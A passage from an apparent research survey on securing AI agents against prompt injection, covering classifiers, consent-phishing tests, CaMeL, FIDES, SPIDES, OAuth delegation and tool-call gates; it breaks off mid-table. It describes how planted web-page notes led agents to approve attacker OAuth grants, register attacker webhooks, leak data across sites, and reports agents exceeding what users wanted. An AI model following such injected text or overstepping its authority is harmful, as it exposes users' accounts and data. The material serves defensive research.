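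In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Automatic review is less reliable when the danger depends on what the user meant. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent, usually because it detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

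Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer refused 99.3 percent of requests in synthetic injection tests covering data theft and running hostile code. They also found ways to mislead it, and do not expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, Auto-review reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the success rate against those models averaged only 0.09 percent without it, so the test provides little evidence about how much auto mode helped.

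These classifiers catch obvious harm better than a tired reviewer does, but they know only what the user has typed. The main advantage of asking the user is that they may know something they haven't typed, such as that a folder contains the only copy of a file.

### An agent that presses the button

Consent phishing predates AI agents. An attacker registers an application with an online service and lures someone to the service's genuine consent screen, where the application requests access to their account. If the person is signed in and approves the request, the attacker gets access without learning a password. The screen is meant to ensure that the account's owner makes the decision, but a browser agent in the owner's session can also press the approval button.

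*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could make an agent do this. The agents ran on browser-use, an open-source framework, with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 as the model.

In the consent scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. An attacker has added a two-sentence note to the page, claiming that the export is waiting on an access review. The review is on another site, where an outside application requests access to the user's billing workspace. In the webhook scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. An attacker has added a note to the guide with an outside web address to register. If the agent registered it, the service would send the account's billing events to that address.

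Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 registrations). When harmless text replaced the note, they did so in none of 92 runs. Like Zenity's attacks on Atlas, the notes made the harmful action look like part of the work. They never told the agent to ignore the user. The consent screen made no difference, even though it displayed the word "privileged" and one version asked the reader to review the request before approving.

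Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 in its prompt that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The model still approved access in 7 of 10 attacks. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the note as untrusted and used standard OAuth wording. A developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have thought the instruction was a strong defence.

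The rate of 73 out of 73 applies to direct notes in plain view. When Hossen put a less direct note in small print on the labelled pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in 4 of 10 runs, and the older GPT-5.4 approved it in none.

### Why the access outlasts the session

Closing the browser would not undo either action. An application uses the tokens from an OAuth grant on its own servers, without the user's browser or cookies, and can renew them if it also has a refresh token. The application keeps its access until the grant expires or someone revokes it. A user who doesn't know about the grant has little reason to look for it.

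A registered webhook requires even less from the attacker, because the service sends each new event to the registered address until someone removes the webhook. One wrong click by the agent can therefore expose later billing events. The 2025 thefts through Drift showed how useful such lasting access can be to attackers, although in that case they stole tokens that customers had knowingly granted.

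### The authority envelope gate

Hossen's defence lets the service decide whether to complete the action. Before the agent opens any page, software records the actions that the user's task authorises. For an access grant, this record names the application and the account, and for a webhook it gives the exact address. Hossen calls the set of authorised actions the task's authority envelope. If *E* is the envelope and *r* the agent's request, the service completes the request only if

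*r* ∈ *E*

Text on a page can change *r* but not *E*. A request for a summary authorises no grants, so its envelope is empty and the service rejects any approval the agent sends.

The agents followed the attacker's notes just as readily with the gate in place. They sent 103 requests in 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every one. The service completed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named that action. In another test, the user authorised access to an archive workspace, but the page requested access to the main one. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong workspace in all five runs, and the gate blocked it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and did not approve.

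The attacker could still influence what the agent told its user after the gate blocked an attack. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate blocked, the agent's final answer recommended approving the access review. A user who followed that advice would complete the attack themselves, so the service should report the rejection to the user directly.

All of this ran on a local test server that required no login or further confirmation, and the main tests used two models. The program that worked out the envelope recognised only two fixed forms of task. Real users phrase requests in many ways, and misinterpreting them could block a wanted action or allow a harmful one. The envelope would also have to name the permissions that an application may receive, because the test version did not compare those permissions with the task.

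The service must also know that an agent is using the session, and it must receive the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot alter. A company whose agents use its own applications can arrange both, but an outside service would have to support the scheme. Users would also have to give more specific instructions. "Complete any pending setup tasks" contains no address, so the gate would reject a legitimate webhook from the guide until the user repeated the request with the address included.

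A service could instead require a fingerprint or a tap on the user's phone, neither of which a browser agent can normally supply. Hossen did not test this. A code sent by email would be weaker, because the agent read such codes in the user's mailbox in the attacks on Comet and Claude in Chrome. A fingerprint shows that the user is present, but the user still has to understand the request.

### A description that the page cannot write

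Attackers can falsify the description in an approval prompt, so that the user approves a different action from the one the agent will take. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) proposes a prompt that neither the web page nor the model can write.

Before the agent submits a form that could have lasting effects, trusted code in the browser reads the form's actual destination, recipient and amount. It compares the recipient and amount with the user's typed request and adds a warning if the user did not mention them. It also warns when the user asked only for information but the agent is about to submit something. The browser shows these details and any warnings on a card in its own interface, outside the page, with refusal as the default. When the form is sent, the browser checks the recipient and amount again and cancels the action if either has changed since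 the user approved it.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks, on several models. Attacks succeeded in 78 percent of runs without confirmation, 72 percent with an ordinary confirmation, and none with the card. The agents completed 78 percent of legitimate tasks with the card and 80 percent without confirmation.

This evaluation used a programmed rule in place of real users, and the rule refused every action that carried a warning. The result shows that the browser could identify the attacks in these scenarios, but not that a person would read the card. The same rule could have blocked the actions without showing a card. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a study with real users, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that many users would approve actions by habit.

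The card blocked no legitimate tasks, but the test made this easy because the user had always named any outside recipient or amount in advance. Someone who asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill usually doesn't know the amount, so the card would warn about that payment too. A user who sees that warning every month may learn to ignore it.

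## System designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

Hossen's gate works even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Other researchers have also assumed that a model will sometimes be deceived, and have designed whole agents so that the software around the model limits the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

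Researchers call such defences deterministic because they enforce a fixed rule, whereas training and filters only make a successful attack less likely. If the rule is right and the software applies it correctly, an attacker gains nothing by rewording an instruction or trying it 200 times. But a fixed rule also blocks some actions that the user wanted, and much of the research is about blocking fewer of them.

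### CaMeL

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models, an arrangement known as the dual LLM pattern. One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

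1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model, which returns a value such as a name or a summary.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
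5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and these records, then allows or denies the call.

Debenedetti and colleagues call the records capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, each one describes a piece of data and does not itself grant access to anything.

### Sending a file to an address in the notes

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the budget to the address in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the planning model might write:

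```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reading_model("Find the email address", notes)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to delete a folder. The planning model never reads the notes, and the program has no line that deletes anything. The reading model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as the address.

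A more effective attack is to replace the address in the notes with the attacker's own. The program then runs as written, and its last line would send the attacker the budget. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, which other people can edit, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient denies the call. Nikolaou and colleagues use such a rule for a similar plan that takes Bob's address from chat messages.

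The same policy would deny the call even if the notes were genuine, because it checks where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The user would have to confirm the address or type it in. A looser policy could allow the call whenever the recipient already has permission to read the budget. That would still keep the budget from the outsider without interrupting most legitimate requests.

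CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring someone's approval before isolating a computer, and can return a faulty plan to the model for repair.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft design called FIDES, which gives every piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part lists who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are those that the two have in common:

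*readers*(*x* and *y*) = *readers*(*x*) ∩ *readers*(*y*)

If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

FIDES can then apply two rules before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. It may send data only if

*recipients* ⊆ *readers*(*data*)

The second rule does not stop an injection, but it prevents the injection from sending data to anyone who may not read it.

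The text in the model's context also has a label. If the model read a stranger's email directly, its context would become untrusted and the first rule would block any later consequential action. FIDES therefore replaces the email with a variable, a name that stands for the hidden text and that the model can pass to tools. In the budget example, FIDES would hide the notes, and a policy requiring a trusted recipient would stop the email from being sent, as in CaMeL.

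Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time and lets the planning model open a variable, after which restrictions apply. The planning model can also query a separate reading model that can return only a few possible answers. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. The planning model receives only a yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy may let it continue. An attacker could still cause a false calendar entry, but not a different kind of action.

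### What the two designs guarantee

In CaMeL, an injection cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model finishes writing it before the agent reads anything untrusted. The plan can contain branches, such as sending a reminder only if a payment is late, but the model must write every branch in advance. FIDES gives the same protection until the planning model opens a variable. After that, an injection can influence the next step, and safety depends on the policy blocking that step.

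Neither design fully prevents leaks through the agent's choices. Suppose an agent emails a supplier only if a confidential budget exceeds a certain amount. The email may contain nothing secret, but the supplier can infer something about the budget from receiving it. Costa and colleagues guarantee only what they call explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying of data but not such inferences. Preventing these inferences would mean blocking almost every outgoing message after the agent had read something confidential. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, finds the same leak in a CaMeL-style plan that branches on data. The analysis does not test CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to prevent this leak.

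CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a system of three agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. Each agent ran CaMeL without data policies. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as its user's words and emailed the details to the attacker.

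Sending untrusted data between agents through a separate channel closes this gap, because the data keeps its label. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the separate channel. Few of the benchmark's attacks seem to have exploited the gap, given the 0.2 percent rate, but an attacker who knew of it could.

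### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, with and without policy checks. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The researchers measured task completion separately, without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
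| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both agents. Hiding text behind variables mainly helped FIDES complete more tasks under those checks, about 8 percentage points more on average. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16 points. Travel tasks were an exception for GPT-4o, partly because it often used the variables incorrectly.

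The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a company could not do for attacks it had not yet seen. They also excluded injections that only changed some text or caused an action the policy allowed. A zero therefore means no attack broke the policy, though the injected text may still have had some effect.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. They consider this comparison unfair because it compares a protected agent that gets no human help with an agent that acts without any check. Many real agents ask the user before each consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when it cannot show that the action follows the policy. In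 their tests, basic labels reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, also takes the policies into account when it plans. If an email contains ten tasks, Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but each one matters more, because a user who vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction makes that instruction trusted.

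### Plans that depend on what the page says

FIDES failed many of the banking tasks because those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. The right actions depended on what the agent read in 44 percent of the banking tasks, compared with 5 percent of the office tasks. Critics of these designs can argue that open-ended browsing is more like the banking tasks. Someone who asks an agent to find a suitable flat cannot say in advance which pages it will need, and a model that never reads a page cannot choose which of its links to follow.

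In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reply that computer tasks are more predictable than they look. They adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planning model writes a program that covers many possible situations, such as a cookie notice appearing or a browser already being open. As the program runs, the reading model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

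The design was tested on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence, the protected version succeeded 28 percent of the time on the first attempt and 57 percent of the time when it had five attempts. The first-attempt figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because the other assumes that someone can tell which of the five attempts worked. The results still show that an agent can do some of this work with a plan written before it sees the screen.

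An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. Most plans include a step that closes cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The reading model reported a cookie notice, the program clicked it, and the agent landed on the attacker's site without leaving its plan. Two further checks, one against the page's code and one by a second model, did not reliably stop such attacks. CaMeL's policies are little help here because the same click command can close a notice or delete an account, depending on what is under the pointer.

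*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by labelling the parts of a web page. An online shop would mark its customers' reviews as untrusted and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The browser software hides both from the model at first. On sites where the user may have an account, the agent can click or submit a form by itself only if no untrusted text has influenced it. It can send data only to sites allowed to receive that data. It asks the user before doing anything these rules don't allow.

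To test SPIDES, the researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls the model's output whenever it has read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53 to 73 percent succeeded against SOPGuard, which asks the user before data moves between sites. SPIDES completed 67 to 86 percent of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. SPIDES is the strongest answer so far to the objection, because the agent can adapt its plan to the page and still follow a fixed rule.

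However, SPIDES would require website owners to label their pages, and it treats any unlabelled part of a trusted site as trusted. If a shop forgot to label its reviews, its customers' agents would be exposed to any malicious instructions in them. The researchers supplied correct labels for all their test sites, so the results do not show how often real owners would make this mistake.

*Prismata* (2026) shows the agent only the kinds of content its task requires. A separate model chooses those kinds by reading the user's task but not the page, and the software removes the rest. An agent that cancels a subscription, for example, does not need other users' comments. This filtering does not help if the user wants a summary of those comments.

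*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* largely accepts the objection. It argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommends building agents for narrower jobs whose steps a developer can predict.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Google and Microsoft have published research code for CaMeL and FIDES, but Zverev and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that most defences in actual use were still probabilistic, such as training and filters. Companies have also proposed simpler designs that do not track individual pieces of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tells developers to let an agent have at most two of three properties in one session:

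- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes things or communicates externally.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes such as deleting a folder.

Some agents need all three properties. Meta describes an email assistant that reads new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. Meta also shows how to remove each property. The table applies these options to an assistant that answers a company's customers.

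| Property removed | Meta's restriction | Effect on customer support |
|---|---|---|
| [A] | Read mail only from trusted senders | New customers get no answer |
| [B] | No access to private data | The assistant cannot look up an order |
| [C] | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | An employee checks each reply |

Only the third version is of much use, and it is really a drafting tool. Meta accepts this result and says that an agent with all three properties should not work autonomously and needs human approval or some other reliable check. Meta also warns that people may approve actions without checking them.

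The rule also requires developers to recognise what counts as sensitive. Cline's maintainers could reasonably have thought that their issue-sorting agent lacked property [B] because they had restricted its GitHub token, but they had overlooked the shared cache. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

An agent may change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then permanently turns off outside communication before it opens internal systems. The agent can use both public and private sources in its research, as long as it doesn't have to send the result anywhere.

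### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a design of this type that users can turn on in ChatGPT. It mainly removes ways for ChatGPT to send data out. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations on 13 February, intended for executives and security teams. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal and smaller business accounts.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so it sends no request to the live site. ChatGPT cannot display images in ordinary answers, which blocks the method Rehberger used to send data out in 2023. The setting also disables agent mode and Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, and code that it writes in Canvas, its editing window, cannot use the network.

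Lockdown Mode removes many of the benefits of connecting ChatGPT to other services. Search results may be old or missing. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when either conflicts with its protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* describes this tradeoff as worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data. OpenAI says most people do not need the mode, and users can turn it off for a single chat.

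In company workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay available in this mode, and an app that can write to a place an attacker can read may still leak data. OpenAI advises against enabling such apps and does not promise that the mode prevents all leaks. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, so a developer's coding agent needs separate restrictions.

Lockdown Mode also does not stop ChatGPT from reading injected text in an uploaded file or a cached web page. That text could still make ChatGPT give an employee the wrong bank details, as in Bargury's 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The mode leaves ChatGPT's memory on, so a false statement could in principle carry over into a later chat in which the user has turned the mode off.

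## Giving the agent less authority than its user has

Lockdown Mode imposes the same limits on every task. An agent can instead receive a separate, smaller set of rights for each task, which leaves little excess authority for an attacker to use. The agent's permissions then matter more than whether the model was deceived.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured deception and harm separately. Let *I* be the set of actions that the user's task authorises and *q* the model's request. The model is compromised if

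*q* ∉ *I*

and harm follows only if the service also carries out *q*. Hagverdiyev let a model read hostile text, recorded its next request and sent that identical request to four versions of a service. One version accepted a broad token that covered every action. The other three accepted only the actions and resources that the task required.

The test covered 128 scenarios with files, calendars, mail and payments, and used five small models that run locally. After reading the hostile text, the models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 harmful requests, which made up between 8.9 and 37.8 percent of valid decisions, depending on the model. The three restricted versions carried out none, although the hostile text influenced the models just as much.

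A result of zero was likely because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct list of permitted actions for each scenario and the attacks required actions outside it. The experiment shows that a correct list works, but not that anyone can produce one for a real request. After a refusal, the models took a safe next step in 54 to 100 percent of cases, but Hagverdiyev did not check whether they finished the user's task.

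### Recording both the user and the agent

A service cannot give an agent fewer rights than its user unless it can tell the two apart. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, offers one way to do this. The agent's software sends an authorization server one token for the user and one for the agent, and receives a new token. The new token can name the user as the subject and the agent as the actor, which the standard calls delegation. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the user.

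With both names, the platform could require that the employee and the agent each have access to the salary database described earlier, so the employee's request would fail. The log could also show which agent acted for which person. But a token that identifies the agent can still give it access to the user's whole mailbox.

Newer proposals build on this record. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a draft called AI Agent Authentication and Authorization treats each agent as a running program with delegated authority and emphasises that the user's context must stay available for access decisions and audits. Okta's Cross App Access gives a company's identity provider, the system that signs employees in, more control over connections between agents and applications. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025),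 El Helou, Troiani and colleagues object that Cross App Access does not check whether the agent's request matches what the user asked for.

When one agent passes work to another, the second should receive only part of the first one's authority. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an editor's draft, calls this attenuation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope by its permitted resources *R*, action types *A* and data classes *D*, together with a set *X* of forbidden combinations of actions. Combining two scopes gives

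(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

so permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate. A company could, for example, let an agent read customer records or send outside mail, but not both in one session. Such a rule becomes less precise if the system groups actions broadly, for instance if it counts a short reply and a mass mailing as the same type.

It must also be possible to withdraw a delegation without disrupting other users. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that keeps a shared agent available after one delegation is withdrawn, as long as another valid chain of permission leads to it.

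### What a scope leaves out

An OAuth scope, such as files.read, specifies a type of access. It does not specify the task's purpose, which documents are relevant, who may receive the result or how often the agent may use the permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the scope also does not expire when the task ends.

A precise request can therefore still require broad permissions. The user may want to send 100 dollars to Bob, while the bank's scope allows any transfer. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can include details such as an amount, but the application has to know them when it asks for permission. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to transfer a quarter of their bank balance. The amount depends on what the agent finds later, so no fixed scope can express it. The paper proposes PAuth, a system in which the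 user's task serves as the authorization. Services would accept only the operations the task implies, and no permission would remain afterwards.

A developer may have no single least-privileged scope to choose. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined published permissions from Google and Microsoft. Google's catalogue of 517 APIs sometimes lists several scopes for an operation, any one of which is sufficient, and leaves the developer to choose. The study also found two permissions that were each minimal and sufficient, although neither covered everything the other did. Microsoft's own privilege rating gave both the same value.

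### Matching the token to the task

El Helou and colleagues, at Cisco, propose that the authorization server choose scopes based on the user's request. A trusted proxy records the request before passing it to the agent. When the agent asks for a token, the server compares the scopes the agent asked for with the recorded request and grants only those the task seems to need. An ordinary authorization server doesn't receive the user's request, so it can evaluate only what the agent asks for.

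In El Helou and colleagues' more accurate method, a language model receives the task and one tool's name and description, and decides whether the tool is suitable. They tested this with GPT-4o on synthetic tasks based on 12 MCP servers. The table shows results for tasks that needed one, two or three tools. The last column is an estimate from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

| Tools the task needs | Needed tools approved | Unneeded tools approved |
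|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | About 7% |
| 2 | 82% | About 10% |
| 3 | 57% | About 13% |

A task can fail if the server refuses even one required tool. If the errors were independent, all three tools would be approved in only 0.57³, or 19 percent, of the hardest tasks. El Helou and colleagues measured a false negative rate of 78 percent for these tasks, so about 22 percent passed. The method did better on a public dataset whose tasks mostly spell out each action, approving 86 percent of the needed tools in three-tool tasks.

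GPT-4o is an old model, and newer methods may be more accurate. *CAPMAS* (2026) trained a small model to predict privileges, and it got the set exactly right in about 91 percent of cases on average. The two percentages measure different things. An error rate of 9 percent would still interrupt a lot of work or leave some agents with privileges they do not need.

El Helou and colleagues chose the inappropriate requests at random, mostly from tools on the same server. An attacker could instead request a dangerous tool that looks relevant to the task, and might succeed more often. The authorization server also relies on tool descriptions, which a malicious MCP server can write to suit the attacker.

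### Which websites the agent may use

A browser agent has no such list of tools, because the same click can open or delete an email. In December 2025 Google described a limit on Chrome's agent called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. Sets that left out Gmail would have stopped the 2025 attack on Comet before it got there.

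The protection depends on what decides which sites are relevant. If the agent decides, hostile text can persuade it that Gmail is relevant. Google gives the decision to a separate component that does not read web pages. That component has to judge mainly from the user's request, which may not name any site. If it allows too few sites, the agent cannot continue, but each unnecessary site it allows weakens the protection.

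*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that Chrome's two modes are too coarse. An agent allowed to write on a shopping site can add an item to the basket, but it can also place the order or change the delivery address.

### Rules supplied by the website

ceLLMate, a browser extension, checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. Meng and colleagues first tried to stop an agent from opening a particular site directly, but it got there through a search engine. Rules about clicks would be no better, but the request that places an order has an address and a format that software can recognise.

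The website's developers publish an agent sitemap, which matches these requests to named actions such as ViewCart and PlaceOrder. They or another trusted party also write policies for the actions. A language model that sees no web pages reads the user's request and selects the policies the task needs. The user confirms the selection, and the extension enforces it.

Suppose the user asks an agent to buy something on Amazon for no more than $50. The extension reads the total on the checkout page and blocks the order if it exceeds $50. The agent could still place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders.

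To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that acted as a fully compromised agent on GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. The attacks included attempts to delete projects, steal access tokens and give the attacker access. The user's tasks were only to comment on an issue or upvote it. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

The model that selects the policies makes some mistakes. Three models chose the right policies in 94 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the type of website. On 32 shopping tasks where they had to choose both policies and a value, such as a price limit, they got both right 81 to 97 percent of the time. One model confused a wish list with a shopping basket and allowed the agent to add items to the basket.

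The larger obstacle is getting websites to take part. Meng and colleagues had to write GitLab's sitemap themselves. They doubt that most websites will soon offer MCP connectors and note that most sites took about two decades to adopt TLS, the standard for encrypted connections. Sitemaps could spread just as slowly, although a company or volunteers can write one if the site's owner doesn't. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user may have no more protection than before.

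### Same-origin checks for agents

Wang and colleagues measured how often agents carry private data from one site to another. They built imitations of ten types of website that hold private data, such as banks and pharmacies, and of five sites where an attacker can write: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first did a task with the user's data on one site, then an ordinary task on another site that contained hostile instructions. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks did not count.

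They ran three open-source agents 100 times on each of the 50 pairs of sites. Leak rates varied widely. With GPT-5.4 as its model, the browser BrowserOS leaked data from a recruiting site to Reddit in 3 percent of runs, but leaked most types of data to Google Forms every time. Attacks refined by another model worked better, doubling the rate at which an older agent, SeeAct, leaked airline data to Reddit from 42 to 84 percent.

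The researchers had to test Comet and Atlas by hand and ran each pair of sites only three times per model. Three runs are weak evidence about any one pair, since an attack that works half the time will succeed in all three runs one time in eight. The totals are better evidence. On Atlas, 99 of 150 attacks (66 percent) succeeded. On Comet, 61 to 67 percent succeeded, depending on the model. Google Forms contributed heavily to these totals, and without it the rate for Atlas would be 58 percent. These results weaken OpenAI's objection that Roesner and Kohlbrenner had shown no complete injection attack, although the websites were imitations.

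BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker. When a page displayed another site in a frame and the user asked for a written summary of everything on the page, the agent copied private data between the two sites in every run. It did not do so when the user visited the sites one after the other.

Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. When the agent writes new text, such as a summary, the model identifies which earlier texts it used, and the new text receives their labels. If the agent tries to enter that text on a site that does not match all the labels, the browser stops and asks the user.

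SOPGuard reduced the violation rate in BrowserOS to zero on the benchmark. Attacks that tried to corrupt the labels raised the rate only slightly. BrowserOS completed about as many tasks as before and took 2 to 6 percent longer. Detecting hostile pages was less practical. The detector WebSentinel missed at most 1 percent of them but flagged 6 to 44 percent of harmless pages, depending on the site.

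The figure of zero depends on the user refusing every harmful transfer, which is doubtful because people readily approve prompts. It also depends on the model correctly reporting which texts it used. SOPGuard did much worse in Zverev and colleagues' tests, where the attacker controlled the model's output. Labels based on websites cannot stop leaks within a single site, such as the attack through Instagram messages.

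### Checking the values in each tool call

Agent developers usually specify which tools the model may call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating and argues that it doesn't settle whether a particular call should be allowed. An agent might need a refund tool, for example, but someone still has to decide whether it may send $900 to a particular account.

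Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three control which tools an agent can use, but by default none compares the values in each call with a policy before running the tool. The frameworks may check that an account number has the right format, but they do not check whether the company using the agent does business with the account's owner. Developers can add such a check or require human approval, so Mellafe Zuvic describes an unsafe default rather than a specific vulnerability. The audit did not cover Stripe's servers, which may have further checks.

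How much the gap matters depends partly on how often a model attempts a harmful call. In a companion study of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented the attacker's request as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action 60.3% of the time, and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. The study reports no confidence interval for this comparison, and some flagship models did badly. The figures cover attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts, but they still matter to companies that use cheaper models for large volumes of routine work.

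Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, checks each call before the tool runs:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, must be on an approved list.
3. A payment or refund must be a valid number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, a call that changes something must have a trusted key that guards against repeated execution.

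ScopeGate refuses the call if any check fails or an error occurs. In one demonstration, a compromised model issued a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain carried out the change, while ScopeGate refused the identical call because the attacker's account was not on the allowed list.

ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adapted its attacks over 40 rounds. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. An early version accepted the special value "not a number", which a computer does not treat as greater than any ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic corrected the error.

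This evidence comes from one author, who also built the control, and every payment was simulated. The published rules apply the ceiling to each call separately, so an attacker who could make the agent issue many small refunds to an approved account, each with its own key, might still cause a large loss.

### The shared document under four limits

The earlier example shows how much each limit removes. The agent's task is only to summarise a shared document, but the supplier's hidden instructions tell it to email rivals' prices to an outsider and delete the folder containing those prices. Suppose the employee can open 5,000 files on the document site and 20,000 messages in the mailbox.

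| Limit on the agent | Items it can read | Emailing the prices | Deleting the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
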